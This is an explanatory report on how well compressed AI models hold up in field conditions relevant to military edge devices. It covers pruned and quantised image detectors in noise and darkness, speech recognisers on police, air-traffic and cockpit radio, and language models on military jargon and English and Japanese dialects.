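Under fog, blur and compression, the pruned network did about as well as its clean accuracy implies. Under noise it fell short of that level, by 8 points for Gaussian noise and 12 for impulse noise. These gaps depend on the assumed slope, and the YOLO12 results suggest that the slope can be steeper for noise. But even with a slope of 2, the pruned network would still fall short by about 3 points for Gaussian noise and 7 for impulse noise.

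Lighter pruning did far less harm. Removing 70% of the weights reduced accuracy by 3% in fog and 10% in impulse noise, relative to the full network on the same images.

Hooker and colleagues also tested networks on unmodified photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Heavy pruning reduced accuracy on these from 0.9% to 0.4%, a relative drop of 60%, but the network was too inaccurate to be useful even before pruning.

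Two years later, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, although their results for conventional pruning agree with those of Hooker and colleagues. They applied six pruning methods to five networks, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and tested the pruned networks on damaged versions of CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. Two of the methods were conventional, including the one that Hooker and colleagues had used. Both made the networks less robust, especially at high levels of pruning.

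The other four methods come from research on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that are present in a large network from early in training. Two of them use rewinding. The developer trains the network, removes the smallest weights, resets the training schedule (and in one version the remaining weights) to an early stage, trains again, and repeats this until enough weights are gone. These methods matched or slightly improved accuracy on clean images and gave moderate gains on damaged ones. The other two methods start with random weights and never train them, using the training images only to decide which weights to keep. They gave the largest gains on damaged images, but sometimes had slightly lower accuracy on clean ones.

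The studies thus differ in both pruning method and task. Sorting images into ten classes leaves a network more spare capacity than sorting them into ImageNet's thousand. Diffenderfer and colleagues cite another study in which a lottery-ticket method harmed smaller networks more, and they say they don't know why only some methods preserve robustness.

These methods remove individual weights rather than whole units, and Diffenderfer and colleagues note that the memory savings they report would require specialised hardware, which is a further drawback for a drone.

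The two sides of this dispute did not test 8-bit networks on damaged images in the same way. Diffenderfer and colleagues say the earlier study by Hooker and colleagues showed that both pruned and quantised models are more brittle, but that study tested only the pruned models under distribution shift. On clean images, it found that quantisation disrupted the models less than pruning did. Converting to 8-bit fixed-point numbers significantly changed the relative accuracy of 119 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 637 for 90% pruning.

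### Pruned detectors at night

Cygert and Czyżewski (2021), in *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, studied object detectors rather than classifiers, and used real darkness rather than computer-generated image damage. They trained Faster R-CNN on daytime street scenes from European cities and tested it on night scenes from the same collection. They removed individual weights from some versions and whole filters, the small pattern detectors inside the network, from others. They trained each version five times and averaged the results.

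| Version | Day mAP | Night mAP | Relative drop | Relative drop with altered training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 46.8 | 39.2 | 16% | 8% |
| 50% of weights removed | 46.2 | 39.6 | 14% | 8% |
| 80% of weights removed | 45.0 | 38.3 | 15% | 8% |
| 95% of weights removed | 41.4 | 33.1 | 20% | 9% |
| 30% of filters removed | 45.7 | 38.2 | 16% | 9% |
| 50% of filters removed | 44.4 | 36.3 | 18% | 9% |
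| 70% of filters removed | 43.1 | 34.0 | 21% | 9% |

Moderate pruning did not make the detector more sensitive to night. Only the heaviest pruning did, and then by 4 to 5 percentage points.

Training on altered images made a bigger difference than pruning. Cygert and Czyżewski randomly changed the colours, brightness and contrast of the training pictures, turned some of them grey, and added blur and noise. This halved the relative drop of the unpruned detector and brought all seven versions to within about one percentage point of each other. With this training, the detector with 70% of its filters removed scored 38.1 at night, almost as high as the unpruned detector without it. The training lowered daytime mAP by about one point.

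They also added computer-generated damage to a second dataset, and noise again stood out. Every version trained without altered images, pruned or not, scored zero in noise. With altered images in training, the unpruned detector scored 19.4 in noise and the one with 95% of its weights removed scored 6.4. In blur, the two detectors scored 12.6 and 11.2.

Cygert and Czyżewski suggest that this pattern may arise because pruning makes a network more sensitive to fine detail. Noise changes sharply from one pixel to the next, while a change of brightness or contrast affects large areas together. Greater sensitivity to fine detail would also explain the results of Hooker and colleagues, but neither study tested this mechanism directly.

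Pruning also lowered scores most for the rarer classes. Removing 70% of the filters reduced the score for cars, the most common class, from 57.7 to 55.9, and the score for trains, a rare class, from 22.2 to 10.0. Giving rare classes more weight during training raised the score for trains to 18.4. A military detector trained on few pictures of some vehicles could have a similar drop in accuracy on them.

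### Unfamiliar photographs

*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) compares pruning, distillation and quantisation on one task. The researchers, a group at McGill University, used photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon product pages, a cheap webcam and a good digital camera. Each network was a ResNet with between 18 and 152 layers, trained on one source and tested on the other two.

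The researchers rank quantised networks as the most robust, followed by distilled and then pruned ones. Converting the networks to 8 bits lowered their accuracy on unfamiliar sources by only about 1.2 points on average. Distilling larger networks into ResNet-18 gave accuracies of 68.6% to 70.3%, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18, so on this evidence distillation did not make the small network unusually robust. Pruning ResNet-152 to the same number of parameters gave only 41.8%.

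That last figure is the clearest departure from the accuracy line in any of these studies. The pruned ResNet-152 was 89.0% accurate on photographs from its own source, only two points below the ordinary ResNet-18, but it was 27 points behind on unfamiliar sources. The usual test score would not have shown this loss.

However, the pruned networks started at a disadvantage. The ordinary and distilled ResNet-18s both began with all the features learned from ImageNet, a very large image collection. Heavy pruning removed much of what ResNet-152 had learned from ImageNet, and the developers then retrained it on at most a few thousand office pictures. That was apparently enough to relearn those pictures but not to rebuild more general features. An army could make the same mistake by pruning a large detector and then retraining it on a few hundred vehicle photographs. Retraining on a broad collection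 first might avoid this, but Shen and colleagues did not try it.

The comparison also involves different amounts of compression. Quantisation kept every parameter and cut the memory to about a quarter, while pruning ResNet-152 to the size of ResNet-18 removed 81% of the parameters. Light pruning did little harm. ResNet-50 scored 76.6% on unfamiliar sources before pruning and 76.0% with 10% of its parameters removed.

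This also explains why Shen and colleagues seem to contradict Diffenderfer and colleagues, who recommend starting from a large network. Shen and colleagues found that a larger starting network gave a worse result for a fixed final size. But they removed whole filters and retrained on little data, and a larger network had to lose a greater share of its filters to reach that size.

Quantising a larger network did make better use of limited memory than running a smaller one at higher precision, as with YOLO12. An 8-bit ResNet-50 takes up 23 megabytes and a 32-bit ResNet-18 takes up 43. After training on Amazon pictures, the ResNet-50 classified 71% of webcam pictures correctly and the ResNet-18 classified 64% correctly.

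### The choice that fits on a drone

The extra-large version of YOLO12 is seldom an option on a small drone, whose processor is much weaker than the desktop graphics card that Karimov and colleagues used. Even on that card, the 32-bit nano version took 3.8 milliseconds per image and the extra-large version took 61.3, or about 16 images a second. Comparing the smallest and largest networks therefore exaggerates the choice developers have. Comparing nano with the next size up, small, is more useful. In medium noise, moving from nano to small raised the score from 16.5 to 25.2.

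Lower precision can offset the extra time needed to run the small version instead of the nano. At 16 bits, the small version took 3.5 milliseconds, slightly less than the nano version at 32 bits, and its scores on clean and damaged images were practically the same as at full precision. In Karimov and colleagues' timings, 16-bit versions were faster than 8-bit ones at all five sizes, although they describe 8-bit conversion as the fastest option. Converting to 8 bits also reduced accuracy on that card. The balance would be different on a chip built mainly for 8-bit arithmetic, or on one with too little memory for the 16-bit version.

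None of these experiments used military images, and it's hard to say in which direction that skews the results, because a military detector may have few classes to learn but some of them look very alike. The experiments also added computer-generated noise, independent from pixel to pixel, to finished photographs. Real cameras smooth and compress images taken in the dark, which leaves blotches that averaging removes less well than independent noise.

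The timings and most of the scores come from desktop or server hardware and may not carry over to a drone. Niżeniec and colleagues point out that a detector optimised with Nvidia's TensorRT software, which Karimov and colleagues also used, is built for one device and will not work correctly on another. A developer therefore has to convert the network again for the drone's processor and should repeat the noise tests on that version.

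## Tests of speech recognition on radio traffic and spoken dialect

Published tests of speech recognisers on tactical military radio appear to be rare, probably because the recordings are sensitive. The nearest substitutes are police, air traffic and maritime communications, which have short messages, call signs and special vocabulary but no jamming and little gunfire.

### What a radio does to speech

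An ordinary long-range voice radio passes only frequencies between about 300 and 2,700 hertz. Much of the sound that separates "s" from "f" lies above that range. Whisper accepts frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, so most of its input range is empty when it transcribes radio speech.

Engineers express the strength of speech relative to noise in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. *A two-step approach to leverage contextual data* (2022) puts good recordings of air traffic controllers above 20 dB, which means the speech has more than 100 times the power of the noise. Hobbyists' over-the-air recordings of the same kind of traffic are often below 10 dB.

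*Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a study by Singapore's air force, lists static, interference, echo and very fast speech as causes of error. A speaker who starts talking before the transmitter is ready also loses the first syllable, which is often part of a call sign. According to *AI Meets Maritime Training* (Lall and Liu, 2025), stress alters breathing and muscle tension, which changes the rhythm and pitch of the voice.

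*RescueSpeech* (2023), a set of German recordings from search-and-rescue exercises, includes a noisy version that mixes in engines, helicopters, sirens, breathing and radio static at signal-to-noise ratios of −5 to 15 dB. Models can therefore be tested on the same speech with and without noise, just as computed fog allows tests on the same images with and without fog. But noise added afterwards can't reproduce the way people raise their voices and change their pronunciation next to a running engine.

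In *RADE*, Rowe and Valin (2025) used Whisper to compare three simulated radio systems. They passed 500 recordings of read speech through each system and measured the WER at different noise levels. With analogue radio, errors rose gradually as the noise grew. An existing digital system broke down abruptly at about −2 dB in steady noise, because its error correction stopped working. Rowe and Valin's own neural system reached a WER of 30% with a signal 4 dB weaker than analogue radio needed, and 5% with a signal 13 dB weaker. The type of radio can therefore greatly affect a recogniser's accuracy, and a test on analogue static is a poor guide to how a recogniser will handle digital dropouts.

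### Call signs, codes and ordinary word habits

A speech recogniser combines how well each word fits the sound with how likely the word is in that position. Suppose a noisy recording fits the call sign "Anvil" three times as well as the word "annual", but "annual" is 20 times as likely in that position, based on the training text. The combined odds favour "annual" by about 7 to 1. If the recording were clear and fitted "Anvil" 100 times as well, the odds would favour "Anvil" by 5 to 1. Noise and jargon therefore do more harm together than either does alone. Whisper combines sound and word likelihood inside a single network, with no separate setting for each.

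Here is an invented 18-word transmission about two BMPs, which are Soviet-designed infantry fighting vehicles: "Hammer two four this is Anvil six contact two BMPs grid three five one nine moving west over". A speech recognition model could plausibly mistranscribe it as "two for this is annual six contact to bumps grid thirty five one five moving west over thank you".

The clipped start removed one word, "Hammer". Six words are wrong ("for", "annual", "to", "bumps", "thirty" and the second "five"), and the recogniser added two words, "thank you", after the speaker stopped. That makes nine errors in 18 words, a WER of 50%.

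A soldier reading this could correct some of it. "Thirty five", for example, still gives the right first half of the grid reference. But the soldier could not tell from the text that "nine" has become "five", an error that puts the vehicles 4 kilometres too far south. Radio operators say "niner" and "fife" so that listeners don't confuse the two numbers, but those pronunciations are also unusual in a recogniser's training data.

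The Los Angeles Times' *Detecting Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’* (2024) describes a Ukrainian unit of 50 people who work out what Russian code words mean by comparing what they hear on the radio with drone images and maps. A speech recogniser could save them typing, but they would still have to make that comparison.

### Chicago police radio

The most detailed public test of speech recognition on two-way radio is in *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024). Srivastava, Chou and colleagues collected about 62,000 transmissions, or 46 hours, from 11 of Chicago's 13 dispatch zones. They used 33 hours for training and split the rest between development and final tests.

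On the final test, which used police radio, Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate (WER) of 50.0%, and the newer large-v3 had 50.8%. Srivastava and colleagues cite WERs for large-v2 of 2.7% on LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading books aloud, and 25.5% on a test of noisy speech at home that researchers designed to be hard.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples from the intended use, cut the word error rate (WER) of a 616-million-parameter recogniser from Nvidia's NeMo family from 53.8% to 27.0% on the development recordings. On the final test, the WER was 27.3%. It was only slightly higher, at 30–31%, in two dispatch zones that were absent from training and had different speakers, streets and antennas.

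People found the recordings difficult too. When two people transcribed the same audio, the median WER between their transcripts was 25.9% for professionals and 28.9% for the rest. About 13% of transmissions contained something a transcriber marked as unintelligible. A WER of 27% may therefore be close to the lowest that this test can measure, because some of the "errors" are probably mistakes in the reference transcripts. This doesn't show that the recogniser transcribes as well as a person. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the human and recogniser figures are not directly comparable, since people heard long stretches of audio while the recogniser got one transmission at a time.

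Numbers caused many of the errors before fine-tuning. The NeMo recogniser wrote "for" instead of "four" and "to" instead of "two", and also misrecognised "Robert", a code word for the night shift. Whisper's most common confusions included "twenty" for "two" and "thirty" for "three". Some of these may come from formatting. If an officer says "two four" and Whisper writes "24", software that spells this out as "twenty four" creates an error, although both digits are right. After fine-tuning, the recogniser made fewer mistakes with jargon, but its common confusions still included "six" for "two" and "two" for "three".

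Recent results on similar audio are not much better without fine-tuning. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (October 2026) reports a mean WER of 48.2% on Baltimore police radio for the best off-the-shelf recogniser it tested, again Whisper large-v2. A fine-tuned version still favoured and missed similar words to the original. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) measured a WER of 32% on police body-camera sound, which has street noise but no radio channel, though the test covered only 484 words.

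In the body-camera study, cleaning the sound first with neural speech enhancement consistently increased the errors. Such software removes noise that people find annoying, but it can also remove parts of the speech. In Chicago, the estimated sound quality of a transmission was only weakly related to its WER, so Srivastava and colleagues also doubt that noise removal would help much. *Noise-Robust Automatic Speech Recognition* describes a recogniser built for radio interference that still had a character error rate of 32%.

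### Accented air traffic control

Wee and colleagues tested Whisper on air traffic control speech in Southeast Asian accents, using recordings from an internal repository of Singapore's air force. They fine-tuned two versions on 37 hours of this audio. They also ran versions that another team had fine-tuned on ATCO2, a collection of real air traffic radio. They tested all the models on ATCOSIM, which contains clean recordings of simulated European air traffic control.

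| Whisper version | Fine-tuned on | WER on ATCO2 | WER on ATCOSIM | WER on Singapore audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (244 million parameters) | Nothing | 96.4% | 91.1% | 122.6% |
| Small | ATCO2 | 42.5% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
| Small | Singapore audio | 57.4% | 51.1% | 9.8% |
| Large-v3 (1,550 million) | Nothing | 79.0% | 80.4% | 93.4% |
| Large-v3 | ATCO2 | 37.6% | 46.3% | 55.3% |
| Large-v3 Turbo (809 million) | Nothing | 89.9% | 81.7% | 119.7% |
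| Large-v3 Turbo | Singapore audio | 51.5% | 41.1% | 11.8% |

The small version's fall from 122.6% to 9.8% is the largest improvement in any of these studies, but the starting figure is doubtful. *ASTRA* (2026) cites a WER of 24.0% for untuned Whisper on ATCO2, whereas Wee and colleagues measured 79.0% even with the large version. After fine-tuning, the figures are 16.7% in *ASTRA* and 37.6% in Wee and colleagues' study.

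A difference in scoring rules could explain much of this. Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling (2025), in *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription*, recorded German pilots in interviews and a cockpit simulator. Whisper large had a WER of 68.5% on the raw text and 52.1% after software standardized capitalization, punctuation, spelling and number format in both its transcripts and the reference transcripts, so about 16 points of the original error came from differences in how the words were written. If Wee and colleagues compared raw texts, their fine-tuning partly taught the model how the air force writes numbers.

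The trained models also did poorly on collections they were not trained on. The small version that scored 9.8% on Singapore audio had a WER above 50% on both other collections, which Wee and colleagues attributed to differences in accent, place names and phrasing. In Chicago, moving to new dispatch zones raised WER by only about 3 points, probably because the police force, the codes and the city's way of speaking stayed the same. An army that trains a recogniser on its own exercises may likewise see a small rise in errors across its own radio net and a much larger one on an ally's.

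An average WER can also hide unusable messages. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) reports a mean WER of 26.8% for a collection of live air traffic recordings, but 24% of the transcripts had a WER of at least 40% and 9% were above 60%. Software that picks out the call sign failed much more often on such transcripts. Giving the software the positions of nearby aircraft and the type of command raised its accuracy by up to 15%.

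With that kind of context, a bad transcript can still be useful. In *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025), a system identified which aircraft each transmission came from and what the pilot intended with high accuracy, despite a fairly high word error rate. An army knows the positions and call signs of its own vehicles and could use them the same way. It has far less of this information for enemy radio traffic, and enemy speakers try to hide their intentions.

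### How far a little local audio goes

Fine-tuning on an hour or two of recordings can greatly reduce WER. The large model fine-tuned on ATCO2 was trained on only about two hours of it. Nareddy and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on 158 clips of up to 30 seconds, a total of at most 79 minutes. With the same text formatting before and after, the large version's WER fell from 52.1% to 26.4% and the small version's from 69.2% to 39.1%. The true gains may be somewhat smaller, because they chose the best of three training settings for each version and tested on only 40 clips. They consider a WER of 26% too high for reliable use.

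Training on local audio can make up for a much smaller network. Srivastava and colleagues trained a recogniser with 41 million parameters from scratch on their 33 hours of police radio. Its WER on the development recordings was 51.9%, close to the 51.4% of Whisper large-v3, which has nearly 40 times as many parameters and was trained on about 5 million hours of speech. Starting from a pretrained network was still far better, with a 120-million-parameter NeMo recogniser reaching 27.7% after training on the same police audio.

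In *Contextual Biasing to Improve Domain-specific Custom Vocabulary Audio Transcription without Explicit Fine-Tuning*, Lall and Liu (2024) found that fine-tuning raised the WER of all four Whisper sizes by 1 to 4 points on recordings of ships' officers in a simulator in Singapore. They conclude that they had too little data, but they had 17,000 ten-second training clips (about 47 hours), more than the Chicago team used. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, is a more likely cause. Theirs was 0.005 to 0.01, at least 50 times the highest rate that Srivastava and colleagues tried, and rates that high can wipe out what a network has already learned.

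As an alternative, they left Whisper unchanged and added a small network that steers it towards a list of expected words. The list contains standard maritime phrases, ports and other place names, which the software stores as a tree of word fragments. At each step, the added network looks up which fragments could continue a listed word and estimates how well each fits the sound. If none fits well enough, the software keeps Whisper's own choice.

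| Whisper version | WER, original | WER, fine-tuned | WER with the word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 40.3% | 41.9% | 29.3% |
| Base | 31.1% | 34.2% | 19.5% |
| Small | 39.8% | 41.2% | 28.2% |
| Medium | 27.8% | 31.4% | 11.1% |

Without the list, Whisper medium turned the port authority "Keppel Control" into "capital control" and "starboard side" into "star but side". With it, both came out right. (Base beats the larger small version in every column, so the labels of those two rows may be the wrong way round.)

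A list suits an army's own radio net, because the signals officer who issues new call signs can supply them in advance. It helps less with an opponent's code words, which are unknown until someone works them out. The simulator test also favours the list, because the officers were following the phrase book it came from. The recordings contain simulated bridge conversations, not speech received over a marine radio. The 2025 maritime study builds on the same speech work and claims an accuracy of about 91%, but gives no new WER.

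### Whether small recognisers lose more

The cockpit recordings offer the best comparison, because Nareddy and colleagues ran six Whisper versions on easy and hard speech from the same setting. The easy speech comes from interviews, which are calm but use aviation terms. The hard speech comes from a simulator, where pilots talk over each other and switch between German and English as they work through checklists and emergencies. The table gives the WER after standard text formatting and before any fine-tuning.

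| Whisper version | Parameters (millions) | Interviews | System failures | Decision-making | Landing | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 38 | 59.0% | 94.6% | 104.3% | 87.4% | 112.0% |
| Base | 74 | 41.5% | 94.4% | 81.4% | 119.2% | 103.7% |
| Small | 245 | 34.9% | 79.9% | 60.9% | 86.2% | 93.6% |
| Medium | 773 | 37.5% | 67.5% | 54.3% | 67.6% | 60.1% |
| Turbo | 815 | 25.1% | 65.4% | 46.1% | 75.4% | 60.1% |
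| Large | 1,559 | 23.8% | 50.1% | 42.7% | 65.5% | 45.7% |

Two pairs of versions had similar error rates in the interviews, so a better starting score can't explain the gaps between them in the simulator. Small was slightly better than medium in the interviews but 7 to 34 points worse in all four simulator scenarios. Turbo was almost as good as large in the interviews but 3 to 15 points worse in the simulator.

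The second pair matters more for edge devices, because Turbo is a compressed recogniser. OpenAI made it from large-v3 by cutting the decoder, the part that writes the text, from 32 layers to 4. As with the heavily pruned image classifiers in noise, most of the accuracy lost to compression does not show up on the easy test. However, the simulator recordings total only 85 minutes, and some of the difference may come from the mixture of languages rather than from how hard the speech is to hear.

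The air traffic results point the same way. Of the two versions fine-tuned on ATCO2, large-v3 was ahead of small by 5 points on ATCO2 itself, by 8 on ATCOSIM and by 15 on Singapore audio. Of the two fine-tuned in Singapore, small was 2 points better than Turbo on local audio but 6 and 10 points worse on the other collections. (Only the small version had training with artificial radio distortion, so the second comparison is not purely one of size.)

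Results on police radio contradict this, at least for the NeMo family. Without fine-tuning, versions with 120 million, 616 million and 1.2 billion parameters had WERs of 51.5%, 53.8% and 53.1%. After fine-tuning, the smallest had a WER of 27.7% and the middle one 27.0%. The NeMo versions handle only English, while Whisper's small versions have to fit many languages into a similar number of parameters, so Whisper may have fewer for each language. The smallest NeMo version is also three times the size of Whisper tiny. Srivastava and colleagues did not report how accurate the three versions are on clean speech, so it is unclear whether the larger ones were better there to begin with.

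After fine-tuning on the cockpit clips, Whisper tiny still had a WER of 66.3%, and its gap to large had grown from 36 points to 40. The gap between small and large shrank from 17 points to 13. Small needs about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, according to Wee and colleagues, while large-v3 needs about 10. For a device that can't hold the large version, a fine-tuned small model seems a sensible choice, but tiny seems to lose too much accuracy to justify the memory it saves.

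### Words that nobody said

Some recognisers write fluent text when there is no speech. Whisper produces a transcript one word fragment at a time, choosing each from the sound and the text it has already written. Silence and static carry no information about words, so the choice depends on what usually comes next in a transcript. A typical result is a polite stock phrase, like the "thank you" in the invented transmission.

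Unlike Whisper, the NeMo version that Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned classifies each short slice of sound as a word fragment or nothing, so it tends to leave words out when the sound is unclear. On Chicago police radio before fine-tuning, the two Whisper versions added 14 to 17 words for every 100 spoken, while NeMo versions of this type added 4 to 6. The NeMo versions missed 17 to 22 words in every 100, compared with 11 to 16 for Whisper. The difference is consistent with the two designs, although not all the added words came from silence.

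An invented order is arguably worse than a gap, because a reader who sees a gap knows to ask for a repeat. Lall and Liu used a voice activity detector, a program that separates speech from silence, to remove the silent parts before Whisper could fill them with invented words. On a poor radio link, a strict detector will also remove faint speech, and a lax one will let static through.

Recognisers could also learn to mark speech as unintelligible, though neither Whisper nor NeMo has a symbol for it. Some of the Chicago team's own models learned one from the human transcripts, but they often output it for words that people had understood, such as "four" and "two".

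### Dialect and mixed languages

Dialect changes both sounds and words, and a transcript doesn't show which caused an error. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by giving four language models the same sentences as text and as speech. The models had to translate sentences in standard Japanese and 20 dialects into English. For speech, the team connected each language model to the part of Whisper large-v3 that processes sound.

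Robustness here is the score on dialect divided by the score on standard Japanese, so 1 means no loss. BLEU, which counts word sequences that match a reference translation, gave a robustness of 0.73 to 0.86 for text and 0.64 to 0.78 for speech. Unfamiliar words and grammar therefore account for a good part of the loss, and pronunciation usually adds to it. A score that compares meanings gave 0.88 to 0.93 for speech, so BLEU probably overstates how much meaning the models lost.

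A model with a higher robustness ratio can still perform worse on dialect. On one set of spoken sentences, LLM-jp had the highest ratio (0.78) and Llama the lowest (0.70), but Llama had the higher BLEU score on dialect, 0.206 compared with 0.160. LLM-jp's ratio was high because its score on the standard language was already low and had less room to fall. The smallest of the four models, Sarashina, with 3 billion parameters, was about as robust as a Japanese version of Llama with 8 billion. The two were trained on different data, so this is only weak evidence that size doesn't affect robustness.

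The speech ratios are also flawed because people recorded the dialect sentences, while a computer voice read the standard ones, for which no human recordings existed. The ratios therefore mix the effect of dialect with the effect of using a synthetic voice, and for several dialects they were even well above 1.

Training on a few thousand dialect recordings improved robustness for most dialects, although the training and test sets contained different sentences and mostly different dialects. Further training of the Whisper component also helped, especially with Tsugaru, a northern dialect that had been among the hardest to recognize. The same approach might help with spoken Arabic, whose regional varieties differ in sound and vocabulary from the formal written language, but the Japanese figures are not a basis for estimating how much.

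Many Ukrainians mix Ukrainian and Russian within a conversation or even a sentence, which adds a problem that a single dialect doesn't have. When the German pilots switched languages, Whisper sometimes translated their speech instead of transcribing it. It wrote "Good" for "Gut" and "The blue system is of course lost" for a sentence spoken mostly in German. WER counts nearly every word of these translations as an error, although they preserve the meaning. If Whisper did the same with Ukrainian speech, an analyst searching the transcripts for a particular Ukrainian word could miss it.

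## Tests of text models on military jargon and dialect

A language model can fail to interpret a soldier's message even when every word is correct and another soldier would understand it. As with tactical radio, published tests on real field messages appear to be rare. Most of the evidence comes from questions about military doctrine and from studies of civilian dialects.

### How unfamiliar text goes wrong

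A language model splits text into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. Common words usually have their own token, but the model builds rare words from fragments. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026), a University of Notre Dame study, gives the example of the German question "Regnet es heute" ("Is it raining today"). Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, has a single token for "heute" (today) but splits the South Tyrolean form, "heinte", into "he" and "inte". Neither fragment means "today", and the two probably seldom occur together in the model's training data.

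The splitting of dialect words into more tokens is only part of the problem. The average number of tokens per word rose from 1.78 in standard German to 1.88 in German dialects, and from 1.82 in standard Italian to 2.14 in Neapolitan. Although the rise was smaller for German, accuracy on a test of recognising what a user wants, such as setting an alarm, fell by 33 points for the German dialects and 23 for Neapolitan. Differences in vocabulary and grammar probably matter too.

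Abbreviations cause a different kind of error, because the model may have learned another meaning for the same letters. In the invented message "2 KIA at north bridge", KIA means "killed in action". On the web, Kia is usually a make of car, so a model summarising the message might report two vehicles. In a longer report, words like "stretcher" would point to the right meaning, but field messages are often too short to include such clues.

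A language model can also repeat errors from a faulty transcript. If a speech recogniser writes "two BMPs" as "to bumps", a model that summarises the transcript might report rough ground, because it can't check the recording. The summary will probably also read more smoothly than the transcript and so lack the odd wording that might have warned a reader. An army can give the model a list of abbreviations with each message, but the list won't catch a wrong digit in a grid reference.

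### EdgeRunner 20B and the doctrine tests

In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) at the company EdgeRunner AI further trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, for military use. The training data were 1.6 million questions and answers that other language models had written from military documents and websites. The original model generates about 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air, so it can run on a soldier's laptop, although it is several times larger than most small language models.

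They compared the resulting model with GPT-5, then one of the strongest cloud models, on four new tests. Both models have low, medium and high settings for how much they reason before answering. The table gives the results at the medium setting.

| Test | Questions | How the team made it | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | With AI help; three Army officers checked it | 27% fewer | No |
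| Combat medic | 446 | With AI help; three Army officers checked it | 32% more | No |
| Cyber operations | 142 | One former Army expert wrote it without AI | 39% more | No |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | With AI help; three Army officers checked it | 5% fewer | Yes |

Across all three effort levels, EdgeRunner was significantly better than GPT-5 in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two: the medic test at high effort and the general test at low effort. FitzGerald and colleagues call the other seven ties and conclude that their model matches or exceeds GPT-5 except in those two comparisons.

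The smaller tests do not support so strong a conclusion. A tie means only that the test did not establish a difference, and with 142 questions even 39% more errors can be due to chance. The general test is larger, so it is more convincing. But the company has not published absolute scores, so the error rate could have risen from 2% to about 3% or from 20% to about 28%.

The published descriptions of the four tests don't mention slang, dialect or noisy transcripts. The sample questions are full sentences in standard English, such as "How do artillery units provide counterfire support in a contested EW environment?" (EW is the official abbreviation for electronic warfare.) EdgeRunner keeps the remaining questions secret for security reasons, though US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Its software also offers speech and translation, which the tests don't cover.

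Success on such questions doesn't show that a model can cope with field language, partly because the questions closely resemble the training data. The team used an adapted version of the software that had generated the training records to produce material for the three AI-assisted tests. They removed exact and near duplicates so that the model could not repeat memorised answers, but the style and subject matter stayed similar. The cyber test is more independent but also the smallest.

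Second, the questions test whether a model knows doctrine, but to answer a field message, a model must first work out what the soldier means. A soldier might type the artillery question as "redlegs jammed, no comms, how do they hit back" ("redleg" is American slang for an artillery soldier). A model could know the doctrine perfectly and still misunderstand the question. To measure robustness, a test would have to ask each question in its original wording and as a field message, then compare the scores, as the fog experiments did with images.

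Other military benchmarks have the same limitation. Park, In and colleagues (2026) built the one in *SALUTE* from doctrine and defence news. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests 21 models on 519 prompts based on doctrine, including the law of war and rules of engagement, and reports their accuracy and refusal rates.

Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, attributed the weak performance of general models on US Army tasks to specialised vocabulary and jargon. According to *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a defence research team also stressed that chatbots need accurate knowledge of military language. Models are easier to test on doctrine, which is public and has official answers, than on field messages, which are often secret and may have no agreed interpretation.

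### Written dialects

Civilian researchers have done the paired test for dialect. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite six standard benchmarks in 18 English dialects and 20 varieties of learners' English, then compared seven models' scores on the original and rewritten questions.

The reported drops were up to 12.5% for dialects and 46.3% for learners' English. Most dialect losses were much smaller, averaging 1.3% on tests of knowledge and 4.7% on tests of reasoning. The largest dialect losses were on WinoGrande, where a model has to choose which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.1 there on the original questions, 90.0 in the dialect of south-east England and 68.3 in Newfoundland English. A force that recruits or fights in one region would learn little from the average over all dialects.

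Some of these losses may come from faulty rewriting. A second language model checked whether each change preserved the meaning, but people who reviewed a sample of the changes it accepted found that about one in six did not. Such errors could make a question unanswerable or change the correct answer. WinoGrande is especially vulnerable because a single pronoun or verb ending can be the only clue to the answer.

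The study also provides little evidence about edge models. The three open models tested have 70 to 72 billion parameters, and the other four are cloud models of undisclosed size.

*DialectLLM* (Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of sizes, with 17 models starting at 0.6 billion parameters. To make the dialect more natural, linguists checked the rules for vocabulary, spelling and grammar. Native speakers preferred the resulting text to text from the older Trans-EnV method in 98.8% of pairs. An Irish reviewer had found "thou" in Trans-EnV's Irish English and called it archaic.

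One task was to identify which of nine national varieties of English a conversation was in. Accuracy rose with model size before levelling off among the largest models. Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, was right about 70% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 32%. On conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters did worse than always answering "British" would have, as did the Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

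Always answering "British" scores higher than one might expect because many short conversations contain nothing that rules out British English, and the benchmark accepts any variety that fits. Longer conversations contain more clues and usually have only one right answer. Small models did worse on them, which suggests that they were mostly guessing common varieties rather than using the clues.

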